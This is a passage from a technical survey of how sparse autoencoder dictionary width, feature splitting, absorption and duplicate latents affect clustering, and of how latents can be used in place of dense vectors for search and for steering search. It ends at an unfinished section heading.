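In their 2024 work on scientific abstracts, O'Neill and colleagues compared dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents. All three astronomy dictionaries had a latent for periodicity, meaning signals that repeat at regular intervals. The widest also had one for nearly regular brightness changes in blazars, which are galaxies with a jet pointing towards Earth. This is feature splitting, in which narrower latents divide up the cases that a broad latent covers in a smaller dictionary. The widest dictionary still had the broad latent alongside the narrow ones, but wider dictionaries don't always keep it.

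Some new latents don't come from a split. The widest dictionary also gained latents for Lyman break galaxies and for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models of the universe. Their closest match in the smaller dictionaries was a latent for luminous blue variables, a type of star. O'Neill and colleagues suspect the only connection is the similar abbreviations (LBG, LTB and LBV). The smaller dictionaries apparently had no latent for either subject, not even a broader one.

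Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that properties get latents roughly in order of how common they are in the training data. Let pᵢ be the share of training texts that have property i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all properties outside the m most common. Under their assumptions, a well-trained dictionary of width m will have a latent for property i if

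pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant. A wider dictionary has a smaller T(m), so rarer properties meet the condition. Suppose the shares fall with the square of the rank, so that the tenth most common property is a hundredth as common as the first. The number of properties that are sure to get a latent then grows with the square root of m, and going from 16,384 latents to 65,536 only doubles it. This is a minimum, and in simulations the autoencoders recovered many more properties.

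The shares in this formula come from the autoencoder's training data, not the user's collection. Apologetic refusals could make up a third of a user's texts and still have no latent if they were rare in the training data.

### Results at different widths

Jiang and colleagues repeated their main tests with Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, they compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. One test was to find pairs of properties that tend to occur together. They planted patterns such as Croatian texts with many emojis in a collection of ordinary documents, at a rate of ten texts per thousand. They recovered some of the patterns with the wider dictionary, along with a lot of noise, but none with the narrower one, probably because it often had no relevant latent. None of the narrower dictionary's labels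 contained the word "Croatian" or "Slavic".

A latent may exist even if no label describes it, because labels can be wrong. But if the closest latent covers foreign languages in general, a Croatian text and a Polish text on the same subject could get identical embeddings, and asking for more clusters wouldn't separate them.

For retrieval, Jiang and colleagues also tested a 32,000-latent dictionary for the same model, and dictionaries of 16,000 and 131,000 latents for the 9-billion-parameter model. Scores rose with both width and model size, but width had the larger effect. At 16,000 latents, the two models did about equally well, so for this kind of search a larger reader model doesn't seem to make up for a narrow dictionary.

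Retrieval is less sensitive to feature splitting than clustering is, so better retrieval doesn't have to mean better clusters. Suppose a latent for anger has split into one for anger at companies and one for anger at people. A search for angry texts can add up the activations of both latents and find both kinds of text. Clustering compares the texts with each other, and an angry text about a company may share no latents with an angry text about a person.

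Clustering the synthetic news paragraphs worked with both dictionaries. The comparison is fairly direct, since the paragraphs and their correct groups were the same at both widths, but it is less informative about the effect of width. Even a narrow dictionary is likely to have latents for such common properties, and the test had no finer distinctions, such as between sad and alarming news, for which the extra latents might matter.

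### How splitting changes the similarity between texts

The table shows how three dictionaries could describe two angry complaints, one about a company and one about a neighbour. The latents are invented.

| Dictionary | Complaint about a company | Complaint about a neighbour | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad latents only | anger, complaint | anger, complaint | 2/2 = 1 |
| Narrow latents only | anger at a company, complaint about a company | anger at a person, complaint about a person | 0/4 = 0 |
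| Both | all four that apply | all four that apply | 2/6 = 0.33 |

If a dictionary has only broad latents, two angry complaints about different targets look identical, and no number of clusters will separate them by target. Narrow latents alone create a different problem, because the complaints then have no more in common with each other than with a calm text. If the user asks for two clusters to separate angry texts from calm ones, nothing in the embeddings favors putting the two complaints together.

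The dictionary with both kinds of latent works for either purpose. Two complaints about the same target score 1, two about different targets score 0.33, and a complaint and a calm text score 0. Two clusters would therefore separate angry texts from calm ones, and three could also separate the complaints by target. With this dictionary, the number of clusters controls the level of detail.

Splitting can also be uneven, as in the earlier example of a dictionary with many latents for sadness and few for surprise.

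### Why broad latents stop firing

Peng and colleagues use pets to explain how a dictionary can lose a broad latent. Suppose every text about a dog or a cat is also about a pet. If the autoencoder has only one latent for the subject, that latent fires on all the texts. If it has two, the best arrangement is one latent for "pet and dog" and one for "pet and cat", because each text then needs only one active latent. However, no latent then fires on every text about pets. With three latents, the autoencoder can represent pets, dogs and cats separately, as long as it can use two active latents per text.

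Feature absorption is a partial form of this loss, in which the broad latent is inactive only where a narrower one activates instead. Training favours absorption because the number of active latents is limited. If the narrower latent's direction already includes some of the broad one's, the autoencoder can reconstruct the input without the broad latent and use another latent to represent something else.

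To see how this depends on width, Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on dense embeddings from two models. In one test, they looked for latents that detect words by their first letters. The table shows how often the latent for words starting with "a" fired on words with particular second letters.

| Dictionary width | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
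|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the broad latent missed most of those words. Peng and colleagues' table lists no separate "ah" latent at this width, and the broad latent still fired on every "ah" word. At 131,072 latents, the dictionary had all four narrow latents, but the broad latent again fired on nearly every word. The broad latent therefore missed the most words at an intermediate width.

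Absorption could also affect hedging. Suppose one answer hedges with "perhaps" and another with a medical disclaimer. If a hedging latent fires on both and a disclaimer latent fires on the second, their similarity over these two latents is 1/2. If the disclaimer latent fires on the second answer in place of the hedging latent, the similarity is 0. A user who sees the label "hedging" can't tell from it that the latent doesn't fire on disclaimers.

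Max-pooling probably reduces this problem in long texts, because an answer with a disclaimer may also contain "perhaps" elsewhere. Peng and colleagues' autoencoders had a single vector for each text, so they had no other tokens to pool. Short texts have few other tokens, so max-pooling helps less with them.

The limit on active latents per text also contributed to the drop in the table. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents per text in the dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, and 128 in the two widest. When they raised the limit in the narrower dictionaries to match the widest, the drop disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. A comparison of two dictionaries should therefore consider how many latents are active on a typical input as well as how many exist.

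### When many latents carry the same property

A dictionary can also have several latents that fire on the same texts for the same reason. Suppose two texts share one property, and each has four other latents that the other text lacks. If one latent represents the shared property, their Jaccard similarity is 1/9, or 0.11. If eight latents represent it, the similarity is 8/16, or 0.5. In general, with d latents for the shared property and r other latents on each text, the similarity is

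J = d / (d + 2r)

The property counts eight times in the second case, although the texts are no more alike. A property with many duplicate latents can therefore determine the clusters even if the user considers it minor.

The most obvious candidates for duplicates in the Goodfire dictionary are the 537 latents labelled "Offensive request from the user". If they all fired together, two offensive requests that each activated four other, unshared latents would have a Jaccard similarity of 537/545, or 0.99. But the latents could also detect different kinds of offensive request. One might fire on racist requests and another on sexual ones, with the labelling model giving both the same vague label. Two offensive requests might then share none of the 537. The labels can't distinguish these cases, so the user has to count how often the latents fire on the same texts.

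When Jiang and colleagues looked for properties that occur together, they found some pairs of latents that had different labels but fired mostly on the same or neighbouring tokens. They concluded that such pairs either represented one concept under two poor labels or responded to the same rare token, and they filtered them out of their analysis of real datasets. Different properties, such as hedging and drug doses, may often appear in the same answer, so checking for shared tokens is a stricter test of duplication than checking for shared texts.

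Duplicate labels also interfere with the filter for targeted clustering. If the label that best matches a phrase is "Offensive request from the user", the 537 latents that share it would fill every place in a filter that keeps 100 latents per phrase. They would even fill the 500 places that Jiang and colleagues used for the maths solutions. The filter would then exclude latents for insults or threats, even if they were relevant.

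A similar problem arises when a user switches to a wider dictionary without changing the filter. If a narrow dictionary has 80 latents about anger, keeping 100 latents covers all of them. If a wider one has 300, the same setting covers at most a third, and the clusters may reflect the kinds of anger whose labels are closest to the keyphrase. The number of latents to keep should grow with the number of relevant labels.

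### Using a very small dictionary

Another approach is to make the dictionary so small that each latent is a category. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, did this to find the kinds of steps language models take when they write out their reasoning, such as checking an intermediate result, setting a subgoal, and backtracking. The dictionaries had only 5 to 50 latents, although the hidden states had well over a thousand dimensions.

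The autoencoder was trained on the average of the hidden states within each sentence. It could activate only a few latents per sentence, because most sentences were expected to involve one to three kinds of step. Each latent was one category, so dictionary width set the number of categories. A language model then described each latent from 100 sentences that activated it most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same category.

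To choose the width, Venhoff and colleagues tried ten sizes at each of six layers, for nine reasoning models. They scored every set of categories by averaging three measures, all of which relied on a language model:

- **Consistency** is how accurately the model could tell from a category's description which sentences belonged to it.
- **Completeness** is how confident the model was that sentences fitted their assigned categories.
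- **Independence** is the share of pairs of categories whose descriptions the model rated as clearly different.

Independence penalises splitting, since two versions of "checks a calculation" would count as too similar. The combined score still tended to rise as the dictionary grew. Venhoff and colleagues looked for the point where further growth brought little improvement, which was around 10 to 20 categories overall, and chose between 5 and 15 for individual models. This is a reasonable rule, but it doesn't show that models have 15 kinds of reasoning step, because the scores had no clear peak.

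Small dictionaries seem to be stable. Venhoff and colleagues trained a 15-latent autoencoder with five different random seeds, and on average 93.3% of the latents had a close match in another run. For large autoencoders, they cite an earlier figure of about 30%. People also wrote their own descriptions of the 15 categories for one model, and 14 agreed with the language model's.

The method is less flexible than filtering a large dictionary. A dictionary with 15 latents represents whatever varies most in the training sentences, so a user can't choose to cluster by tone. For a mixture of tax advice and recipes, the latents would probably represent the subject. The method also requires training a new autoencoder for each kind of collection. Since the categories apply to sentences, clustering whole answers would need a further step, such as comparing the share of each answer's sentences in each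 category.

### Merging latents

A user with a large dictionary can merge related latents into one, which counts as present if any member of the group fires. With the right groups, merging corrects all the examples above. The eight duplicates become one latent, so the similarity returns to 1/9. The two kinds of angry complaint match again, as do the two kinds of hedging. However, the clusters can no longer separate the merged cases. To keep both levels of detail, the user can add the merged latent while keeping the originals. For the complaints, this reproduces the dictionary with both broad and narrow latents, which gives a similarity of 0.33.

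Finding the right groups of latents to merge is difficult. Merging latents with the same label is easy and would reduce the 537 latents for offensive requests to one, but it would also combine latents that differ in ways their labels don't cover and miss duplicates with different labels.

O'Neill and colleagues grouped latents by how often they fire together. They call the groups feature families, each with a broad parent and several narrower children, all in the same dictionary. One family from the astronomy abstracts was about machine learning, with latents for neural networks, Gaussian processes and regression, among others. Their procedure has four steps:

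1. Count how often each pair of latents fires on the same abstract, adjust for how common the latents are, and drop weak links.
2. Keep the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop.
3. Point each link from the more common latent to the rarer one, so that the families branch out from the most general latents.
4. Remove the parents and repeat the process to find smaller families, then discard families that are nearly the same.

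A typical family had five to seven latents. A language model wrote one description for each family, and a language model used it to predict which abstracts would activate the family. These predictions had a median F1 score between 0.73 and 0.86 across the six dictionaries. Only 23% to 41% of latents belonged to a family that met the researchers' standard for a clear description, so merging only those families would leave most of the dictionary unmerged.

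Co-firing identifies duplicates well but works less well for absorption. The children in a family rarely fire together, so their connection depends on the parent firing with each of them. In absorption, the parent fails to fire with a child. If the hedging latent never fires on disclaimers, co-firing counts give no reason to group it with the disclaimer latent.

The latents' directions may reveal the connection instead. In Peng and colleagues' dictionary of 2,048 latents, the directions for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained a substantial part of the direction for "a". In the widest dictionary, where the broad latent fired properly, the directions for different letter pairs hardly overlapped. A user could look for pairs of latents that have overlapping directions but seldom fire together, then read examples to decide whether one has absorbed the other's cases.

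### Training several widths at once

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. The first 16,384 latents might form the smallest, the first 32,768 the next, and all 65,536 the largest. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors at every width:

c₁‖x − x̂₁‖² + c₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + c₃‖x − x̂₃‖²

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest dictionary alone, x̂₂ and x̂₃ are those from the larger ones, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ set their weights. Because the smallest dictionary must reconstruct the hidden state without the later latents, the first error would rise if a broad latent near the front stopped firing whenever a narrow later one took over. This should discourage absorption between the levels, though it could still occur within one of them. A user could also cluster the same vectors coarsely with the first block of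 latents and more finely with all of them.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared nested dictionaries with a simpler method, which sorts an ordinary sparse autoencoder's latents by average squared activation and keeps only the highest-ranked ones. Both methods used the second layer of Gemma 2 2B and 50 million tokens of training text.

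The nested dictionaries rebuilt the hidden states more accurately at every size. They also better preserved the distances between hidden states, which is encouraging for clustering, although Peter and Søgaard measured those distances on the reconstructions and not on sets of active latents. But the shortened ordinary dictionaries were easier to interpret, which matters for targeted clustering because it depends on the labels.

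Shortening an ordinary dictionary by removing narrow latents won't necessarily make the broader ones fire where they should. For example, if a hedging latent doesn't fire on disclaimers because a narrower latent has absorbed them, it may still not fire after the narrower latent is removed, and disclaimers could then be left without either latent.

### Whether there is a right width

Peng and colleagues argue that wider dictionaries will eventually recover both broad and narrow properties, provided enough latents can be active at once. In their theory, a model's vectors are sums of a fixed set of basic features, and a wider dictionary recovers more of them. The best width would then depend only on how rare the user's chosen properties are, and extra width would not make broad properties harder to recover.

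Their experiments partly support this. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match with a similar direction in each of the five wider dictionaries. But latents with similar directions can behave differently. At 2,048 latents, the latent for "a" still pointed mostly in its usual direction but missed three quarters of the "ab" words. When Peng and colleagues instead matched latents by their activations, which is closer to what clustering uses, the figures were 60% for one embedding model and 66% for the other.

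They also tested groups of related properties, such as places within larger places and species within larger biological groups. On average, detection at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. One model's widest dictionary contained 114,762 pairs of broader and narrower latents, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

It is uncertain how far this applies to SAE embeddings built from tokens, because Peng and colleagues used finished dense embeddings. The Goodfire dictionary is about as wide as their second widest and has a similar number of active latents, about 121 per token compared with 128 per text. But a token in context and a whole text may need different numbers of latents, so a limit on active latents that prevents absorption in one could cause it in the other. Some clusters may also change from one training run to the next, because only 30% of latents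 matched between large autoencoders trained with different seeds.

A user can check for this by clustering the same texts with two dictionaries and seeing which groups appear in both. Testing the effect of width itself would require texts labeled at two levels, such as whether a text is angry or calm and, if angry, the target of the anger. Researchers could cluster these texts with a narrow and a wide dictionary, first into two clusters and then into more. If splitting is a serious problem, the narrow dictionary should separate angry texts from calm ones better, and the wide one should separate the targets better. If Peng and colleagues are right, a wide dictionary with enough active latents should do both well.

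## Can latents replace dense vectors in ordinary search by meaning?

In ordinary search, a user wants passages that answer a query, whatever their tone. Some latent-based systems perform as well as the dense vectors they started from, although the best dense models still score higher. The latents usually come from a retriever, a model trained to match queries with passages, or are themselves trained for retrieval. Their main attraction is that a vector with few active entries fits into an inverted index, the data structure that makes keyword search fast.

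### Inverted indexes and BM25

An inverted index stores, for each term, a list of the documents that contain it. For the query "womb pregnancy", the software reads two lists and adds up scores for the documents on them, skipping every document that contains neither word. An inverted index wouldn't help with dense vectors, because nearly all their entries are nonzero, so nearly every document would be on every list. Dense search instead compares the query with every document, or uses an approximate method that skips most of them and may miss good matches.

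Latents can take the place of words, with a list for each latent of the documents that activate it. Suppose latent i is active in a share qᵢ of queries and a share dᵢ of documents. A random query and document then have this many active latents in common, on average:

q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + q_m d_m

The number of list entries the software reads per query is the average overlap multiplied by the number of documents. With 8.8 million passages and an average overlap of 1, it reads 8.8 million entries. A search therefore takes little computation if each text has few active latents and no latent is active in almost every text. Pooled token latents don't meet this condition by themselves. *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Formal, Louis and colleagues, 2026) reports a few thousand nonzero values per text before any retrieval training.

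BM25, the standard keyword-search formula, adds up a score for each query term t that occurs in the document:

IDF(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁L)

IDF(t) = log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is how many times the term occurs in the document, N is the number of documents, and n is the number that contain the term. L is 1 for a document of average length and larger for longer ones, and k₁ controls how quickly repeated occurrences stop adding to the score. With k₁ = 1.2 and L = 1, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence and 1.96 for ten, and it can't exceed 2.2. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare terms more weight. In a million documents, a term found in 100 has an IDF of 9.2, while one found in 400,000 has an IDF of 0.4.

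The results below use two measures of accuracy, MRR@10 and nDCG@10. MRR@10 is the average over all queries of 1/r, where r is the position of the first relevant passage, or 0 if the top ten contain none. nDCG@10 gives each relevant passage in the top ten a credit that shrinks with its position, then divides the total by the best possible total. If a query has one relevant passage and it comes third, the query scores 0.33 on MRR@10 and 0.5 on nDCG@10.

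### Latents of a frozen retriever as search terms

Clavié and colleagues published the simplest design, Latent Terms, in May 2026. It involves no training on queries or relevance labels beyond what the retriever has already had:

1. Run ordinary web text through the frozen retriever and save every token's hidden state from the last layer.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents, 16 of them active per token, to reconstruct those hidden states.
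3. For each document and query, sum each latent's activations over the tokens and take the square root.
4. Rank documents with BM25, using the document's value for a latent as f and multiplying by the query's value.

The table gives the average nDCG@10 on BEIR, a collection of 15 search datasets. Contriever and Nomic normally compare one vector per text. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token, which takes more storage but preserves more detail.

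| Model | Usual scoring | Latent Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT, with no retrieval training | not tested | 0.245 |

Ordinary BM25 on words scored 0.419. The gain for Contriever is large, but the one for Nomic depends on tuning. Clavié and colleagues tuned the BM25 settings for each dataset, but also published results with default settings for 14 of the 15. In those default results, Latent Terms averages 0.527 and Nomic's dense vectors average 0.530. Latents can therefore match a good single-vector retriever here, but they don't clearly beat it.

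The benefit was much larger on LIMIT, a benchmark designed to expose the weaknesses of single-vector search. Keyword search put 94.9% of the relevant documents in the top 20, compared with 51.0% for Contriever's latents and only 2.7% for its dense vectors. Contriever's hidden states evidently contain many details that are lost when the model reduces a text to one vector.

Nomic's latents worked much better with BM25 than with a plain dot product, which multiplies the two texts' values for each latent and adds up the results. On five datasets, they scored 0.582 with BM25 and 0.381 with the dot product. As with words, a few latents are active on many texts and most are rare, so BM25 suits them because it discounts common terms.

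The low score for BERT suggests that the latents of a general language model aren't enough for this method. But BERT is a small model from 2018, so a newer model might do better even without retrieval training.

### Training a retriever to use latents

A second design trains the model to choose useful latents. It builds on SPLADE, a family of retrievers that represent each text by weights on the words and word pieces in a language model's vocabulary. At each position in a text, the language model computes a score for every vocabulary item. SPLADE turns these scores into one weight per item:

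uⱼ = max over positions i of log(1 + ReLU(vᵢⱼ))

Here vᵢⱼ is the score of item j at position i. The model can give weight to words that the text doesn't contain, so a passage about the uterus can match a query about the womb. But the vocabulary has separate entries for "Indian" and "indian", and its words belong to particular languages. Latents might avoid both problems.

Formal and colleagues replaced the vocabulary scores with latent activations in a system called SPLARE. They used a frozen, ready-made autoencoder with about 131,000 latents for layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the language model to reproduce the relevance scores of a slower model that processes the query and passage together, and added a penalty on the expected overlap to limit how many latents the model activated. At search time, SPLARE keeps at most 40 latents per query and 400 per document.

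The next table compares it with other models on the retrieval tasks of MTEB, a standard set of benchmarks for embeddings. Scores are average nDCG@10 out of 100.

| Model | English | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| SPLARE, at most 10 query and 100 document latents | 50.1 | 56.0 |
| SPLARE, at most 40 and 400 | 59.3 | 62.3 |
| SPLARE, no limit | 61.4 | 63.8 |
| SPLADE with the same language model and training | 58.9 | 61.7 |
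| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 58.0 | 59.3 |
| Google gemini-embedding-001 | 64.4 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 69.4 | 70.9 |

SPLARE beat one widely used dense model but was about ten points behind Qwen in English. It beat the version that uses words by only 0.4 points in English and 0.6 in the multilingual tasks, and lost to it on code search, 63.0 to 64.3. In the failures that Formal and colleagues examined, the most active latents were too general to distinguish one piece of code from another.

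SPLARE's explanations may also not be accurate, because the labels describe how the latents behaved before training changed the language model that feeds them. In one published example, the latents that contributed most to correctly matching a Tamil query about how many Indians died under British rule included sensible ones for India, colonial powers and military casualties, but also one labelled "references to corporate structure and business dynamics".

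Zong, Vast and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Concepts*, tried a similar design on DistilBERT, a much smaller language model. They first trained an autoencoder with 65,536 latents to reconstruct token hidden states, allowing eight active latents per token. They then discarded the decoder and trained the language model and encoder together for search. Training for both reconstruction and search together gave worse results, possibly because reconstruction preserves details that should not affect search results.

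Their system, SAE-SPLADE, scored an MRR@10 of 0.376 on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. An ordinary SPLADE model with the same training scored 0.377. SimLM, a dense retriever, scored 0.411, but SAE-SPLADE beat it on two smaller sets of MS MARCO queries with more thorough relevance judgments.

SAE-SPLADE also took less computation to run. A query and a passage shared 0.67 latents on average, compared with 1.47 vocabulary items for SPLADE, so a simple search would read about 5.9 million entries instead of 12.9 million. But this reduction seems to come from the limit of eight latents per token. When Zong and colleagues applied the same limit to SPLADE's vocabulary items, the average overlap also fell to 0.67, and accuracy hardly changed.

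In another comparison, they replaced the trained autoencoder with random directions, kept the limit of eight, and trained the system for search as before. MRR@10 fell only from 0.376 to 0.368, though the average overlap rose to 1.16. Starting from real latents helps, but retrieval training can produce a good search system even from dimensions that had no meaning at the start. A good search score therefore doesn't show that a trained retriever's latents still match their labels.

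The three projects found different effects of dictionary width. Formal and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as the width increased from about 16,000 to one million latents. Zong and colleagues saw only a slight gain from doubling the width, and Clavié and colleagues saw no meaningful gain. The projects' reader models and training methods differ too much for us to identify the reason.

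### Concepts from finished embeddings

The third design starts from a dense retriever's single vector for each passage. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) used SimLM to embed the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and about half a million queries. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct these embeddings, giving it 32 times as many latents as the embeddings have dimensions. They stored each passage's strongest latents in an inverted index and ranked passages with a version of BM25 that uses activation strengths in place of word counts.

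| Method | MRR@10 on MS MARCO | Index size |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 on words | 0.183 | 0.67 GB |
| Latents, up to 24 per passage | 0.343 | 0.57 GB |
| Latents, up to 65 per passage | 0.368 | 1.27 GB |
| SimLM dense embeddings | 0.411 | not given |

The larger index scored about 10% lower than SimLM. Most of that loss seems to come from the autoencoder, not the scoring. When Park and colleagues decoded the latents back into dense vectors and searched with those, the score was 0.371, almost the same as with the index.

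SimLM scored 0.185 and the larger latent index scored 0.143 on 988 queries for which BM25 did not rank the correct passage in its top 1,000. For a query about when a pregnant woman's womb rises above the pelvis, the correct passage used the word "uterus", and the two texts shared a latent for uterine anatomy. For the query "when does the fall start", BM25 matched a passage about falling objects. The latents that led to the right passage included one for solstices and equinoxes.

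Using more active latents per text made search more accurate but individual latents harder to interpret. Park and colleagues gave a language model nine passages that strongly activated a latent and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. It was right 85.9% of the time for the autoencoder with 32 active latents per text, and 76.4% of the time for the one with 128.

Annotators who saw the labels and strengths of a passage's active latents could also pick that passage out of ten with 94.3% accuracy. The other nine were random, so the subject alone would usually be enough to identify the right one. Picking out one hedged answer among ten on the same subject would be harder.

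Clavié and colleagues point out that this system used the same collection to train the autoencoder and to test search. A new collection might include subjects that have no dedicated latent.

### How many active latents are enough?

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) tested this problem directly in medical search. They trained autoencoders on embeddings of the medical dataset CURE from three models: Google's gemini-embedding-001, the open model BGE, and MedEmbed, a version of BGE trained further on clinical text. The autoencoders learned to reconstruct the embeddings and to give each query latents similar to those of its relevant passages. Bouchacourt and Brison tested them on CURE's held-out queries and on five other collections.

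On CURE, the latents scored higher than the original embeddings, and accuracy rose with the number of active latents. The original Gemini embeddings had an nDCG@10 of 52.8 out of 100. The latents scored 58.1 with 64 active, 58.8 with 128, 59.9 with 256, and 62.1 with 3,072, which is the number of dimensions in the Gemini embedding. For BGE, the original score was 53.1, and the latents scored 57.1 with 64 active, 59.4 with 128, 60.5 with 256, and 61.9 with as many active as the embedding has dimensions. For MedEmbed, the original score was 52.5, and the latents scored 56.4, 58.5, 59.2 and 60.4 at the same four settings.

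These gains came from training on CURE's relevance labels, not from sparsity. A comparable model trained only to rebuild the embeddings did no better than the original embeddings.

On the five other collections, 64 latents scored worse than the original embeddings in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Using 256 latents improved every score, but only three of the 15 exceeded the original. Gemini's scores fell the most. On NFCorpus, which covers nutrition, its score fell from 42.2 to 33.0 with 64 latents and to 37.4 with 256. On MIRIAD, drawn from medical articles, it fell from 84.9 to 76.3 with 64 latents and to 80.5 with 256. On three collections of questions from online forums, its score with 256 latents fell from 51.4 to 44.8 for bioinformatics, from 32.9 to 26.4 for biology and from 52.5 to 47.9 for medical sciences.

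BGE lost less with 256 latents. Its score fell from 38.2 to 35.6 on NFCorpus, from 77.2 to 73.9 on MIRIAD and from 12.7 to 10.1 on biology, but rose by about one point on the other two forum collections. MedEmbed also gained on bioinformatics, from 25.9 to 28.1, but lost between 0.1 and 2.3 points on the other collections.

More active latents didn't always help on unfamiliar text. For Gemini on medical sciences, going from 256 to 3,072 active latents lowered the score from 47.9 to 38.7. Bouchacourt and Brison suggest that the extra capacity let the model fit CURE too closely. The best setting on the training data may therefore not be the best for a new collection.

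The labels were less reliable on new collections too. A language model used labels based on CURE texts to predict which other texts would activate each latent. For the BGE autoencoder with 64 active latents, the correlation between prediction and activation (0 is chance) was 0.44 on CURE and between 0.23 and 0.33 elsewhere. Five medical experts did better, and their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the latents in that test came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result is weak evidence about typical latents.

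The explanations were most useful when the search failed. One query was about what laboratory monitoring newborns need when they take retinoids, which are drugs related to vitamin A. The search ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer 23rd. Latents for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance favoured the wrong passage, and only the latent for infant health favoured the right one. The right passage described blood tests without using the words "laboratory" or "monitoring", and the latents for laboratories and surveillance didn't fire on it. Dense embeddings wouldn't have shown which concepts were missing.

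A latent can help a search succeed even when its label doesn't fit the texts. For a query about kidney stones and quality of life, a latent labelled "pandemic impact" helped rank the right passage first, although neither the query nor the passage was about a pandemic. The latent may respond to the effects of illness more generally, which would make its label too narrow.

### Steering a search with one latent

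Latents can also change a dense search without replacing it. The software encodes the query's embedding as latents, raises or lowers one of them, and decodes the result into an ordinary dense vector. If the activation of latent i changes by δ, the decoded vector changes by

δwᵢ

where wᵢ is that latent's column in the decoder. Steering is therefore the same as adding a multiple of one direction to the query. The documents keep their existing embeddings.

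Suppose a query about dark matter has the embedding (1, 0), and the direction for criticism of a theory is (0, 1). A neutral paper at (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1 with the query, and a critical paper at (0.8, 0.6) has 0.8. Raising the criticism latent by 0.5 changes the query to (1, 0.5). The similarities become 0.89 and 0.98, so the critical paper now ranks first. In a real embedding, the direction may overlap with particular subjects, and papers on those subjects would also move up.

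O'Neill and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 50 queries about astronomy and 50 about machine learning. For each query, they switched off one of its active latents and raised an unrelated one. A language model compared the top ten papers from before and after the change and tried to identify the changed latents from five options. As a baseline, they had a language model rewrite the query to make the same change. When both methods kept the new query at a cosine of 0.75 with the original, the changes were identified about 20% more accurately with edited latents than with rewritten queries. Changing whole feature families, which are groups of related latents, beat rewriting only when the aim was to reduce a concept.

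Decoding loses some information, so *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2024) added a term to the autoencoder's training to preserve the relevance scores between queries and passages. With 128 active latents, the decoded BGE embeddings had an MRR of 0.346 on MS MARCO, compared with 0.361 for the originals. Searching with the latents directly gave 0.331, or 0.276 without the added term.

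In one example, the query was "What is the primary focus of a university education?" Raising a latent for jobs and salaries increased the number of job-related passages in the top five from two to three. Raising a latent for learning and growth increased the number of passages about learning from three to five.

Kang and colleagues also raised latents that a query shared with its known relevant passages. When they did this in the passages' embeddings, the MRR eventually reached 1.0. Bouchacourt and Brison object that the experiment used the correct answers both to choose the latents and to measure the improvement. The experiment shows that changing the right latent can move a passage to the top, but a user would have to find that latent without knowing the answer.

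More recent work has moved beyond subject matter. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes latents of E5 sentence embeddings that match semantic, syntactic and pragmatic categories. Pragmatic categories concern how people use language in context, so they are closer to tone than to topic. The method reorders search results to fit a user's constraints by holding chosen latents at fixed values.

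*LangSAE Editing* (2026) applies steering to the language of a text, a property unrelated to its subject. Multilingual embeddings can lead a search to rank passages in the query's language above better matches in another. The method identifies latents whose activity differs between languages, suppresses them and decodes the rest into vectors of the original size. This improved rankings, especially for languages with different scripts. A similar method might work for tone, but labelling how much a text hedges is much harder than labelling its language.

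### Why these results don't settle search by tone

The results show that a few dozen to a few hundred latents can carry most of the information needed for ordinary search. But a system could score well on these benchmarks by matching subjects and facts while ignoring tone, so it remains unclear from these results whether those latents could find hedged answers or separate two styles of reasoning. Jiang and colleagues tested this with their own property-based benchmark.

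Methods that improve ordinary search may make tone harder to find. BM25's IDF is zero for a latent active in exactly half the documents, so a latent for formal tone would have no effect on the ranking if it were active in half of the collection. Retrieval training could also suppress a latent for hedging if hedging doesn't help distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones, because activating the latent would add to the overlap penalty without improving the score.

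Clavié and colleagues had a language model sort their retriever's latents into three types. Most covered broad topics such as archaeology, about a third responded to particular words such as "bridge", and about a tenth covered narrow ideas such as buying. There was no type for style, so the classification can't show how many latents respond to it. Someone who wants to search by tone should therefore check that the dictionary has suitable latents before choosing it for its search scores. A general reader model may be a better source of such latents, even if its latents do worse at finding answers.

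## What other methods let a user choose the property?

A user can also search or cluster by a chosen property without a sparse autoencoder (SAE), by giving an embedding model an instruction, searching with example phrases, or having a language model read every text and answer questions about it. For a single property the user can define in advance, one of these methods is often cheaper or more accurate than an SAE embedding. SAE embeddings are more useful when there are many properties, or when the user doesn't yet know which ones matter.

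### Instructions for an embedding model

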